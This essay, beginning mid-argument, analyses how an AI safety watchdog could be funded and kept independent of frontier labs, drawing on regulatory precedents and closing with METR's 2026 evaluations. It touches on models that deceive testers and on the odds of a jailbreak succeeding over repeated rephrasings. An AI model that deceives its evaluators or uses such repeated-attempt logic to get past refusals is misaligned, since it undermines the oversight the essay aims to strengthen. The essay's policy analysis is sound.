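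A drawback of hourly billing is that a more thorough review costs the applicant more. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 called for fixed caps on the NRC's service fees. The caps took effect on 1 October 2026 for reviews that end in a formal safety evaluation. The applicant pays costs above the cap only if it caused them.

Some commenters on the draft rule warned that staff would be reluctant to take on work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have an incentive to delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* generally supported fee reform but asked the NRC to leave out the caps, citing legal and policy concerns. The NRC rejected these objections and said the caps would make costs predictable and staff more efficient. It is too early to know who was right.

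I would expect the objection to carry more weight for AI. 

A reactor design stays the same while the NRC studies it, and the applicant has described it in detail. A model, however, can behave in ways its developer didn't know about, and a tester who finds signs of deception will need many more hours to understand them. A cap would leave the tester short of money for that work. The Standards Body could avoid this by charging a flat fee for the standard tests and paying for any follow-up from a common fund.

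### Public companies and the audit regulator

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. Its main income is an annual accounting support fee paid by public companies and brokers, not by the audit firms. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the 2026 fee at $306 million, with public companies owing $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million.

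An audit firm that resents an inspection therefore has no support fee to withhold. The public companies have less reason to punish the PCAOB, since it inspects their auditors and not them, although they may dislike paying for stricter audits. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a levy on the large businesses that buy access to frontier models. These businesses far outnumber the labs, and they would benefit from the testing. But collecting the money would be harder, and Congress might not like charging customers for a problem the labs created.

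The PCAOB's experience also shows how much power a supervisor gains by approving the budget. Under the process described in the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB sends the SEC an outline, receives guidance, submits a preliminary budget, receives written comments, adopts a final budget and then waits for approval. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the support fee by 18.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB expected to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier.

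King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins calling the agency's oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms. He has a point, because a regulator with guaranteed income and no outside control could waste money or abuse its power. But the cuts also show that a levy protects a regulator only from the companies, so labs with friends at the supervising agency could get the watchdog's budget cut without withholding any money themselves.

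Federal budget law can also restrict money that comes from industry. The White House budget office treats the PCAOB's budget as subject to sequestration, a system of automatic spending cuts. The PCAOB therefore had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, even though the money came from companies. It could use the $22.8 million held back in 2025, so the effect was mostly a delay. A new body would have no money held back from an earlier year, so the same rule would reduce what it could spend in its first year.

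### Governments and the IAEA

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed that governments contribute €377.9 million plus $61.1 million for 2026. The agency starts from the United Nations' budget scale and adjusts it for differences in membership. The largest payer has a base rate of 25%, while the 21 smallest pay 0.001% each. Some members pay a different share of inspection costs, which make up about two-fifths of the budget.

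These contributions are officially compulsory, but the IAEA can't make a government pay. Its only sanction is to take away the vote of a member more than two years in arrears. The September 2026 Korea Times column *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* says that the United States and China together account for 45% of the budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The column says the threat of losing a vote has so far prevented prolonged default, but that threat doesn't apply to a payment that arrives a year late.

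The resulting shortages have been serious. In May 2026 IAEA members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the previous year's assessment, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. By June the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members hadn't paid, according to the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. In September 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, had also warned that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

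The column calls the late payments "bullying behaviour" but doesn't tie them to a particular inspection. Even if the reasons for paying late had nothing to do with the IAEA's findings, the agency would still have to postpone or cancel work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

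A larger reserve would help, and the IAEA's secretariat has proposed one. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* supports raising the agency's working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, enough to cover a month of spending. That would be roughly €37 million, less than a third of what members owed in May.

This record is a caution to people who distrust industry money and therefore want an "IAEA-style" watchdog. Public funding removes the companies' financial leverage over the regulator, but a body that gets nearly half its budget from two governments is in much the same position as one that depends on two labs.

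### An invented example with five labs

Suppose an AI watchdog costs $300 million a year, somewhat less than the PCAOB, and five labs pay for it. All the figures in this example are invented. "Relevant revenue" means what each lab earns from its AI models.

| Lab | Relevant revenue | Payment by revenue | Equal payment | By revenue, with no share above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $150 million | $60 million | $75 million |
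| B | $60 billion | $90 million | $60 million | $75 million |
| C | $25 billion | $37.5 million | $60 million | $75 million |
| D | $10 billion | $15 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| E | $5 billion | $7.5 million | $60 million | $25 million |

If the labs split the budget in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.15% of its revenue, which seems fair, but Lab A then supplies half the budget. Equal payments reduce Lab A's share to a fifth, but Lab E then pays 1.2% of its revenue and Lab A only 0.06%, so the smallest lab pays 20 times the rate of the largest. The last column shows a compromise that caps each lab's share of the budget at the IAEA's base rate for its largest payer. Three labs reach the cap, and the two smallest pay 0.5% of revenue, more than three times what they would pay without it. With only five payers, any rule that makes the watchdog less dependent on the largest lab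 shifts the cost to smaller ones.

If the labs pay by revenue and Lab A leaves, the watchdog loses half its budget. A reserve of $150 million would replace the money for one year. After that, the watchdog would have to halve its spending or double the rate for the other four labs, which would give them a reason to leave too. A 10% surcharge would raise $30 million a year, so building the reserve would take five years. That may be too slow if Hassabis is right about how close artificial general intelligence is, so the labs or the government would have to provide the money at the start.

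If the law obliges Lab A to pay, the reserve only has to cover late payments and lawsuits, so it can be much smaller. Splitting the funding by revenue then becomes reasonable, because Lab A can no longer credibly threaten to withhold its large share.

The law would still have to define relevant revenue carefully. A lab that belongs to a larger company may sell its models as part of a search engine or an office suite, and its accountants could assign most of the income to the rest of that product. A company that gives away one of the most capable models in the world might report almost no revenue from it. FINRA uses several measures of a firm's size, and an AI levy could do something similar, perhaps by adding a minimum charge for every Frontier Lab.

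The watchdog could also raise its $300 million by charging $15 million for each of 20 models. But it would set the frontier threshold itself, so this would give it a financial incentive to lower the threshold. Four more frontier models would bring in another $60 million. Even if the staff never thought about the money, labs would accuse them of being motivated by it whenever they lowered the threshold for good reasons. The FDA's method largely solves this problem. The watchdog would first fix the total at $300 million and then divide it by the number of models it expected, so the fee for each of 24 models would be $12.5 million.

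### Warning signs in a funding agreement

Labs could pledge a large sum to the watchdog and still keep control over it. The first thing to check in a funding agreement is when the money runs out. If labs pledged $300 million a year for two years, renewable by agreement, the watchdog would spend the second year judging their models while asking them to fund a third. Irrevocable pledges would help, as would paying each year's money in advance. Having the labs' commitments end in different years would also help, because the labs couldn't all renegotiate together.

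Gifts for a particular purpose can skew a watchdog's work. If a lab paid only for biological testing, the watchdog would soon know much more about biological risks than about deception. The IAEA's budget document, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, holds the regular budget at zero nominal growth, which means no increase even for inflation, and lists activities that will go ahead only if someone gives extra money. The column in The Korea Times warns that such gifts can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A watchdog could accept extra money only for its general budget, though some donors might then lose interest.

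Companies are likely to offer donated computing power, since several labs or their parent companies have machines to spare, but such gifts deserve particular suspicion. The donor can make its contribution look bigger by setting the gift's value itself. It can run short of machines when a rival's model, or its own next one, is due for testing. Depending on how the machines are set up, its engineers might also be able to see which tests the watchdog is running. The watchdog would do better to take cash and rent machines under an ordinary commercial contract, from more than one supplier if possible. It may still rent from a lab's parent company, but it can then switch suppliers.

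The clause on who approves the budget may be the most important, and it can give the labs a veto that often won't look like one. The agreement might create a finance committee of contributors, or require their consent for any increase above inflation. Either would let the labs keep the watchdog small while still paying everything they owe on time. Models and the cost of testing them change every few months, so a budget that can't grow without the labs' permission could become inadequate within a year.

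## Writing the safety standards when industry pays

A lab with no say over the watchdog's budget could still protect itself by getting the watchdog to adopt weak standards. Pressing a tester to pass a dangerous model is risky, because someone has to falsify or bury a result and someone else may leak it. Under a weak standard, testers can honestly pass the same model. A weak standard also helps all the labs until someone changes it.

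Something like this happened in accounting, where a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the rules for US companies. One rule let a company keep a separate legal entity's debts off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% in equity. The energy company Enron used such entities before it collapsed in 2001. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *Rethinking Private Ordering* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Enron followed the rule strictly in all but one instance and disclosed the transactions. Investors still didn't get the whole picture of the risks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers later used another rule to conceal tens of billions of dollars in liabilities while technically complying, according to Duke Law (2026).

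### Four decisions that labs could influence

Hassabis's proposal leaves the Standards Body to decide which models to test, which risks to test for, what counts as a pass and when to replace a test. The labs would have a stake in each decision.

If only Frontier Labs pay, the threshold for a frontier model also determines who shares the bill. Suppose five labs each pay $60 million toward a $300 million budget. Lowering the threshold to bring in a sixth lab would save each of the five $10 million and cost the sixth $50 million. The five would then have a financial reason to want a lower threshold, and the sixth to want a higher one, regardless of what their models could do. A levy on all AI revenue above a fixed amount would avoid most of this problem, because moving the threshold would change who gets tested without changing what anyone pays.

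The threshold could also rise in a way that exempts dangerous models. Hassabis wants to update the qualifying benchmarks to keep pace with AI capabilities. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes a definition from the chipmaker Nvidia, under which frontier models are the most advanced ones at a given moment. If the threshold rises with the frontier, last year's frontier model drops below it while remaining just as dangerous. Hassabis has warned that open-source models could have today's cyber capabilities within 18 months, and by then a rising threshold might exempt them. The Standards Body could prevent this by also covering any model above a fixed level of cyber or biological capability. But as those capabilities get cheaper, this rule would bring in some of the startups and universities that Hassabis promises to leave alone.

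The choice of which risks to test is easier to overlook. Hassabis would have the assessments cover cyber, biological and agent risks, and check for good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and making a model's reasoning readable to people. The Standards Body would decide what else to add under "other high-risk domains". A lab may sincerely believe that some risks, such as a model's effect on privacy, are outside a safety tester's job. But a model can't fail a test for a risk that isn't on the list, so the Standards Body should have to publish its reasons for leaving one out.

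The pass mark can look much stricter than it is. Suppose a model must refuse at least 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 phrasings has about a 63% chance of getting an answer, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may have a better chance.

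The standard also includes the number of attempts testers make. They need about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. A lab could accept the maximum failure rate but argue for fewer attempts on grounds of cost.

Labs have a lot of money at stake in such details. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that a lab recoups a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. A standard that often required labs to fix models before release could therefore easily cost a lab more than its annual payment to the watchdog.

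Hassabis would replace outdated or "saturated" tests, perhaps every quarter. A test is saturated when most models score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is a good sign on a test of refusals, but on a test of a dangerous capability it means that most models now have that capability. Retiring such a test would remove that finding from the results.

The labs would help write the first tests, so they could suggest ones they already expected to pass. They could then use each quarterly update to propose small changes that look like maintenance. One safeguard would be to run the old and new tests side by side for a quarter and publish both sets of scores.

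### The plan to keep the labs' money away from the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed splitting the work into three functions, each with its own organisation and funding, in an article that the Council on Foreign Relations published on 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi is a former chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. All three consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but think its design will decide whether people trust it.

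The specifications would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for them, and "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process. The labs would instead pay for shared testing tools that make different evaluators' results comparable. An engineering body such as MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, could manage these tools.

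Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing RAND, a research institute that has national-security expertise and can do classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Together they would coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities. The authors say the split would address the conflicts of interest that rules about board seats have failed to prevent.

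The rest of the Council on Foreign Relations plan contains several further conditions:

- Any agreement would combine several years of funding with access to models, including internal ones that a lab hasn't released, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either.
- A small group with security clearances would pass on threat intelligence to improve the tests, but the government wouldn't write them. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the lab in confidence, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.
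- Evaluators would get stable careers, scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job didn't become a stop on the way to a lab.
- Early evaluations would carry only provisional confidence. Certificates would cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day.
- Allied governments and public-interest organisations would have reserved seats, and assessments of effects on rights such as privacy would have protected funding.

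The authors never say who would provide the neutral money. They write near the end that industry can "fund and staff most of what is missing" but can't supply a neutral convener, and they propose that a small coalition draft a fuller design with the companies and the government. The coalition would include the convener, a research institution credible in defence, a civil-society technology organisation, a benchmark-engineering body and a measurement science group. The authors also don't say who would pay for the coalition or the evaluations.

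Congress could pay for the specifications, though it could cut the money in any year. Foundations could act sooner, but some may hold shares in AI companies or depend on donors who do. A levy on AI companies would break the "no dollar" rule if that rule is taken literally. A more workable rule would be that no company may choose the amount, attach conditions or stop paying. A compulsory levy that went through the Treasury would satisfy this rule.

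The sum needn't be large. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting standards for most of the world outside the United States, had operating expenses of £29.6 million in 2025, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is roughly $39 million, about an eighth of the $300 million in the example above. AI standards would probably cost more to write, because draft tests have to be tried on real models, but most of a watchdog's computing bill would come from running the finished tests. This low cost is the best argument for the split, because even a Congress that refused to pay for a whole watchdog might pay for the part that most needs protection from the labs.

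### Whether the split could hold

The plan's weakest point is the boundary between specifications and infrastructure. David Kanter, then MLCommons' executive director, told Fortune (2021) that benchmarks are "about really defining what 'better' means". By that account, whoever builds the shared tools helps set the standard. If the tools could only run short conversations, for instance, the specification writers couldn't require a week-long test of an AI agent.

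MLCommons also has ties to the industry. Google, Intel and AMD were among the consortium's founders, along with Harvard University, and its more than 125 members and affiliates now include leading companies. Such a broad membership makes control by one lab less likely, but many members have a commercial interest in how benchmarks turn out.

The specification writers could stay in control if they ordered the tools themselves and had the right to reject them. They would also need some money of their own to build tools, or the labs could block a test by declining to pay for the equipment.

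Separate funding also doesn't stop companies from influencing the text. When NIST outlined a standard on AI testing, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, sent detailed suggestions based on its member firms' expertise. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked, among other things, for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. Taking part this way is legitimate, and the suggestion may well be good. But civil-society groups with a few staff will find it hard to match such submissions every quarter. Separate funding would usefully prevent the labs from punishing the specification writers financially, but the writers would still hear much more from the labs than from anyone else.

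### How accounting separated its standard-setters from industry

Accounting offers a precedent for making such a separation after an industry has begun writing its own rules. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes accounting as a model for AI in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that AI labs already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check them against it. He prefers a private standard-setter to a federal agency because he thinks the President would control the agency.

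In his account, professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973, and for 25 years it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a reform separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. Board members became full-time, cut ties with their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a monitoring board of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the board "and nothing else". More than 140 jurisdictions now require the resulting standards.

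The foundation's annual report confirms much of this, including its creation in 2001 and the number of jurisdictions. But the Monitoring Board has a less direct veto than Gadinis suggests, because it approves the foundation's Trustees, who appoint the members of the IASB. The Trustees must also raise the money, so the people who choose the standard-setters have to keep the contributors willing to pay.

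In 2025 the Trustees included serving executives of Tata Steel, the Bank of Nova Scotia and South Korea's NongHyup Financial Group, all of which are on the foundation's list of funders. The Bank of Nova Scotia and NongHyup executives also sat on committees that dealt with funding. Other Trustees came from central banks and public institutions, and the Trustees don't write the standards, so this gives funders much less influence than a lab would have if its executive voted on a pass mark. An AI body could still avoid this by barring funders' employees from choosing the people who write its standards.

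### Who pays for accounting standards now

Industry kept funding the IFRS Foundation after the reform. In 2025, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, each gave it $865,652 and also paid licence fees. Each had a partner or senior specialist on the 14-member committee that answers questions about how to apply the standards and can propose narrow amendments. Forvis Mazars, another accounting firm that contributes, also had a seat.

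The foundation has so many funders that no single firm could do much damage by leaving, which makes it much harder to threaten than a watchdog with five funders. One firm's contribution was about 1% of the foundation's £66.1 million income, excluding licence fees and payments from the firm's national affiliates. The IASB's own income was £28.3 million, of which 48% came from jurisdictions, 43% from earned revenue such as licensing, and 9% from companies and other sources. The 9% understates industry's share because some jurisdictions collect their contributions from companies. Germany's contribution, for example, includes payments from Siemens, BASF and the German arms of the big accounting firms.

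Contributions to the IASB are voluntary, and only just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require its standards help to fund it, according to the IFRS Foundation (2025). Some have cut or ended their payments. The chair of the foundation's Trustees told the European Parliament that EU support had not kept pace with inflation (IFRS Foundation, 2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025) reported that the foundation's managing director expected a loss for 2025 and wanted long-term agreements to replace voluntary donations.

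The foundation ended the year with a £1.3 million surplus instead, helped by job cuts, late payments from 2024 and postponed spending. The IASB still ran a £1.4 million deficit, and the foundation is reducing the board from 14 members to 10. The foundation ranks funding as its greatest risk. Copying the whole arrangement for AI would therefore copy its funding problems, which a compulsory levy could prevent.

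Public officials can also put pressure on the standard-setter. In September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins threatened to reconsider letting foreign companies use the international standards when they report to US investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025). He objected to the foundation's work on climate reporting and urged it to give the accounting board "stable funding". Atkins also represents the SEC on the Monitoring Board, where his formal power covers the choice of Trustees, but he can influence the foundation's priorities through his power over access to American investors. That same power had helped to reform the old committee, so an AI standard-setter would probably face pressure both to reform and to change its priorities if a government's recognition mattered to it.

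### What happened at the American board

Gadinis describes FASB as "the same design under a different flag", so its record is relevant to his argument. Schwarcz is much more critical of FASB, writing that most of its members are accountants and people who prepare financial statements, who must comply with the standards they write. Duke Law adds that preparers and auditors hold a majority of its seven seats. Companies and auditors lobby the board, and the SEC rarely uses its power to veto standards. Schwarcz argues that over the past decade FASB has put simplifying companies' paperwork ahead of improvements that investors had requested for decades.

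FASB gets much of its money from a compulsory accounting support fee, so its members' backgrounds and the lobbying are more likely explanations than the threat of withheld donations. Schwarcz's evidence is suggestive, but he doesn't trace the 3% rule to a particular lobbyist or show that donors have swayed the IASB. Still, his argument suggests that an AI standard-setter with secure funding could favour the labs if most of its members had come from them and expected to return.

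Schwarcz would have the SEC review and approve each standard before it takes effect, as he says happens with accounting standards in the United Kingdom. For AI, government approval seems most useful for the pass mark. Experts can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but "how safe is safe enough" is a political choice, as Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* points out. Approval would give a federal official the kind of power that Gadinis wants to avoid. Congress could limit that power by adopting a rule from accounting. According to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, the SEC may recognise a private body's standards only if the body meets criteria in the law, which include keeping the standards current.

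AI is also a harder subject for a standard-setter. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) contrasts established accounting principles with AI concepts such as "fairness" and "explainability", which even researchers haven't agreed how to define. Accounting's standard-setter also had more time, taking 28 years to go from its founding as a club to the 2001 reform, whereas Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. An AI standard-setter would therefore have to start with the separation that accounting reached late.

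### Whether costly standards would protect the largest labs

Large labs might also benefit from standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Suppose each model's review costs its developer $20 million in staff time, security and computing. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $100 billion, but 20% for a startup that earns $100 million. If membership were compulsory, as it is under FINRA, a startup that couldn't afford the review would have to stay out of the market.

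Open-source developers also worry that a standard might require them to monitor their users and cut off anyone who misuses a model. A company that sells access through its own servers can do that, but the developer of a downloadable model can't, because people run it on their own machines. The developer also can't recall old copies after fixing a vulnerability. These risks may justify strict rules for open models, but the rules would also remove a free competitor to the labs that pay for the standard. If the requirements were based on the harm a user could do with a model, instead of the controls its developer must have, it would be easier to tell whether safety was the real reason for strict rules.

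Hassabis's framework would address much of this by exempting non-frontier models and putting open-source representatives on the board. The exemption is the stronger protection, since most startups and university groups wouldn't have to pay or submit anything. A startup would lose it after building a model good enough to compete with the leaders, but by then the model may be just as dangerous as theirs. The board seats offer less protection because Hassabis doesn't say how many there would be, and a lone representative could lose every vote.

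A fixed floor for dangerous capabilities would weaken the exemption over time. The Standards Body could soften this effect with a shorter review for models above the floor but behind the frontier, limited to the capabilities that exceed the floor. Common funds could pay for the smallest developers' reviews.

The fears of weak standards and of costly ones could both be justified. An expensive review with a low pass mark would burden small rivals without stopping any large lab's model, and the work involved could make it look rigorous. Designers should ask for an estimate of what each new requirement would cost a small developer, and for evidence that it would catch problems.

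### Using the labs' knowledge without giving them the decision

Excluding the labs from standard-setting altogether would probably make the standards worse. Nguyen and his co-authors acknowledge that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector. According to Lawfare, the usual case for relying on private organisations is that they can move faster and pay more, since AI regulation needs scarce technical staff who can turn quickly to new concerns. Lab engineers also know things that outsiders would take months to learn. For instance, they may notice that a model scored low on a dangerous task only because the testers gave it poor instructions. Their advice would then make the test stricter.

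The science of measurement is unsettled as well. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when and by whom. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and the UK AI Security Institute is working with other governments' institutes on best practice. A standard-setter that ignored the labs could easily write a precise rule for something nobody knows how to measure.

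*Regulatory Markets* (2026) describes the dilemma as a "technical deficit" in conventional regulation and a "democratic deficit" in industry standards. Open procedures can reduce the democratic deficit while keeping the labs' advice. The International Accounting Standards Board makes its technical decisions in public meetings, publishes the papers in advance and consults the public on every proposal. An AI standard-setter could publish each lab's comments and its own replies. Employees on loan from the labs could help build a test, but they shouldn't vote on its pass mark.

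The questions in held-out tests would have to stay secret, but the standard-setter could publish the risk being tested, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It would also need to set a deadline for comments, or labs could delay a stricter standard by raising new technical doubts each quarter. The old standard should stay in force until its replacement is ready, so that a delay doesn't leave models with no standard to meet.

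## Testing models when the developer pays for the test

A strict standard does little good if testers pass models that don't meet it. The best evidence on whether test results depend on who pays the tester comes from outside AI, from pollution audits in India and bond ratings in the United States.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed to hire and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, as auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years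 in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

The study covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
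- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, but rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of rechecks fell in that range. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Plants under the new arrangement then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

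In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two arrangements, so better auditors don't explain it. Auditors with the same training gave different verdicts depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks alone would be a weak incentive, for instance, if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

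The central pool also differed from what Hassabis proposes because the researchers had raised the money for the study, so the experiment doesn't show that a pool filled by the plants themselves would have worked as well. The new arrangement also didn't get more plants to take part. About 70% filed a report in each year, much like the other plants, although the regulator could close a plant for not filing.

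Pollution audits also differ from AI tests in that a second team can measure a chimney's emissions with the same instruments and expect a similar number. Testers have no equally settled way to measure deception in a model, so two honest teams could disagree. The kind of cheating would probably differ too. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees for work that should have cost a typical textile plant around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings. AI testers seem more likely to run too few tests than to invent results.

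### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit ratings the closest analogy to labs funding their own evaluators. Most rating agencies use an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the company selling a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors instead. It began charging issuers in July 1974, four years after its rival Moody's.

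Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

In a study of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. This pattern would be unlikely if S&P had simply revised its methods.

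The study has no random assignment and relies on a single agency's switch. It also doesn't establish that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh while investors were paying. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives that possibility some support, finding that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract the bias. A similar bias could arise if the businesses that buy access to AI models paid for the tests, because a company that has built its products on a model has reasons not to want the model withdrawn.

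The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-pays, concluding that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities sensibly, but they could still have rated all of them too generously. A sensible ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous requires judging it against a fixed threshold.

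Payment seems to have had a much smaller effect on bond ratings than the whole package of changes had in Gujarat, perhaps because S&P published its ratings under its own name and investors could later see which bonds defaulted. A well-known AI tester would also have a reputation to protect. But if a lab's model is close to the pass mark, a small shift in the lab's favour may be enough for it to pass.

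### Shopping among assessors and squeezing a single one

A developer that can choose among several assessors can go from one to the next until it gets the verdict it wants, even if none of them is corrupt. Suppose each of five assessors independently has a 20% chance of passing a particular unsafe model. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a developer that tries all of them has about a 67% chance of at least one pass.

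Real assessors use similar tests and tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers the developer's chance of getting a pass from at least one of them. Competition for customers would raise it. If each assessor became slightly more lenient to win business and passed the model 30% of the time, the developer's chance would rise to 83%.

Charging for each attempt might discourage developers from shopping for a pass. Duflo and her colleagues mention a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies under which issuers paid for ratings upfront. But a frontier lab would hardly notice a few wasted fees. It would care more about a rule that made every attempt public, because customers would then see if a model had passed once and failed four times.

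With a single body, the developer's chance falls back to 20%, provided it can't keep resubmitting the model. Submitting five slightly altered versions would give it almost the same series of chances as going to five assessors. Developers could also still shop around if each lab picked its own auditor, whether from the outside auditors Hassabis wants to encourage or for the audits promised in the White House accord, a voluntary commitment that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026.

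A single testing body has one budget, which its funders can cut. If a cut reduced the attempts per test from 300 to 100, the chance of seeing no failures in a model that fails 1% of the time would rise from about 5% to 37%, even with equally honest testers and the same standard.

One solution is to keep several assessors and have the watchdog decide which one tests each model. The developer then can't choose a lenient one, and an assessor with separate funding could reveal that the others were doing too little.

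### What evaluators need from the labs besides money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has almost no financial ties to the labs. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors, including Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Yet its two main investigations of 2026 show how much an evaluator can depend on the labs without taking their money.

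The first exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements in which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval. But each company could redact its own non-public information. It could also leave unannounced at any point before it approved that information for publication. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

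METR's own account is evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from companies that don't pay it. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have left those claims out anyway.

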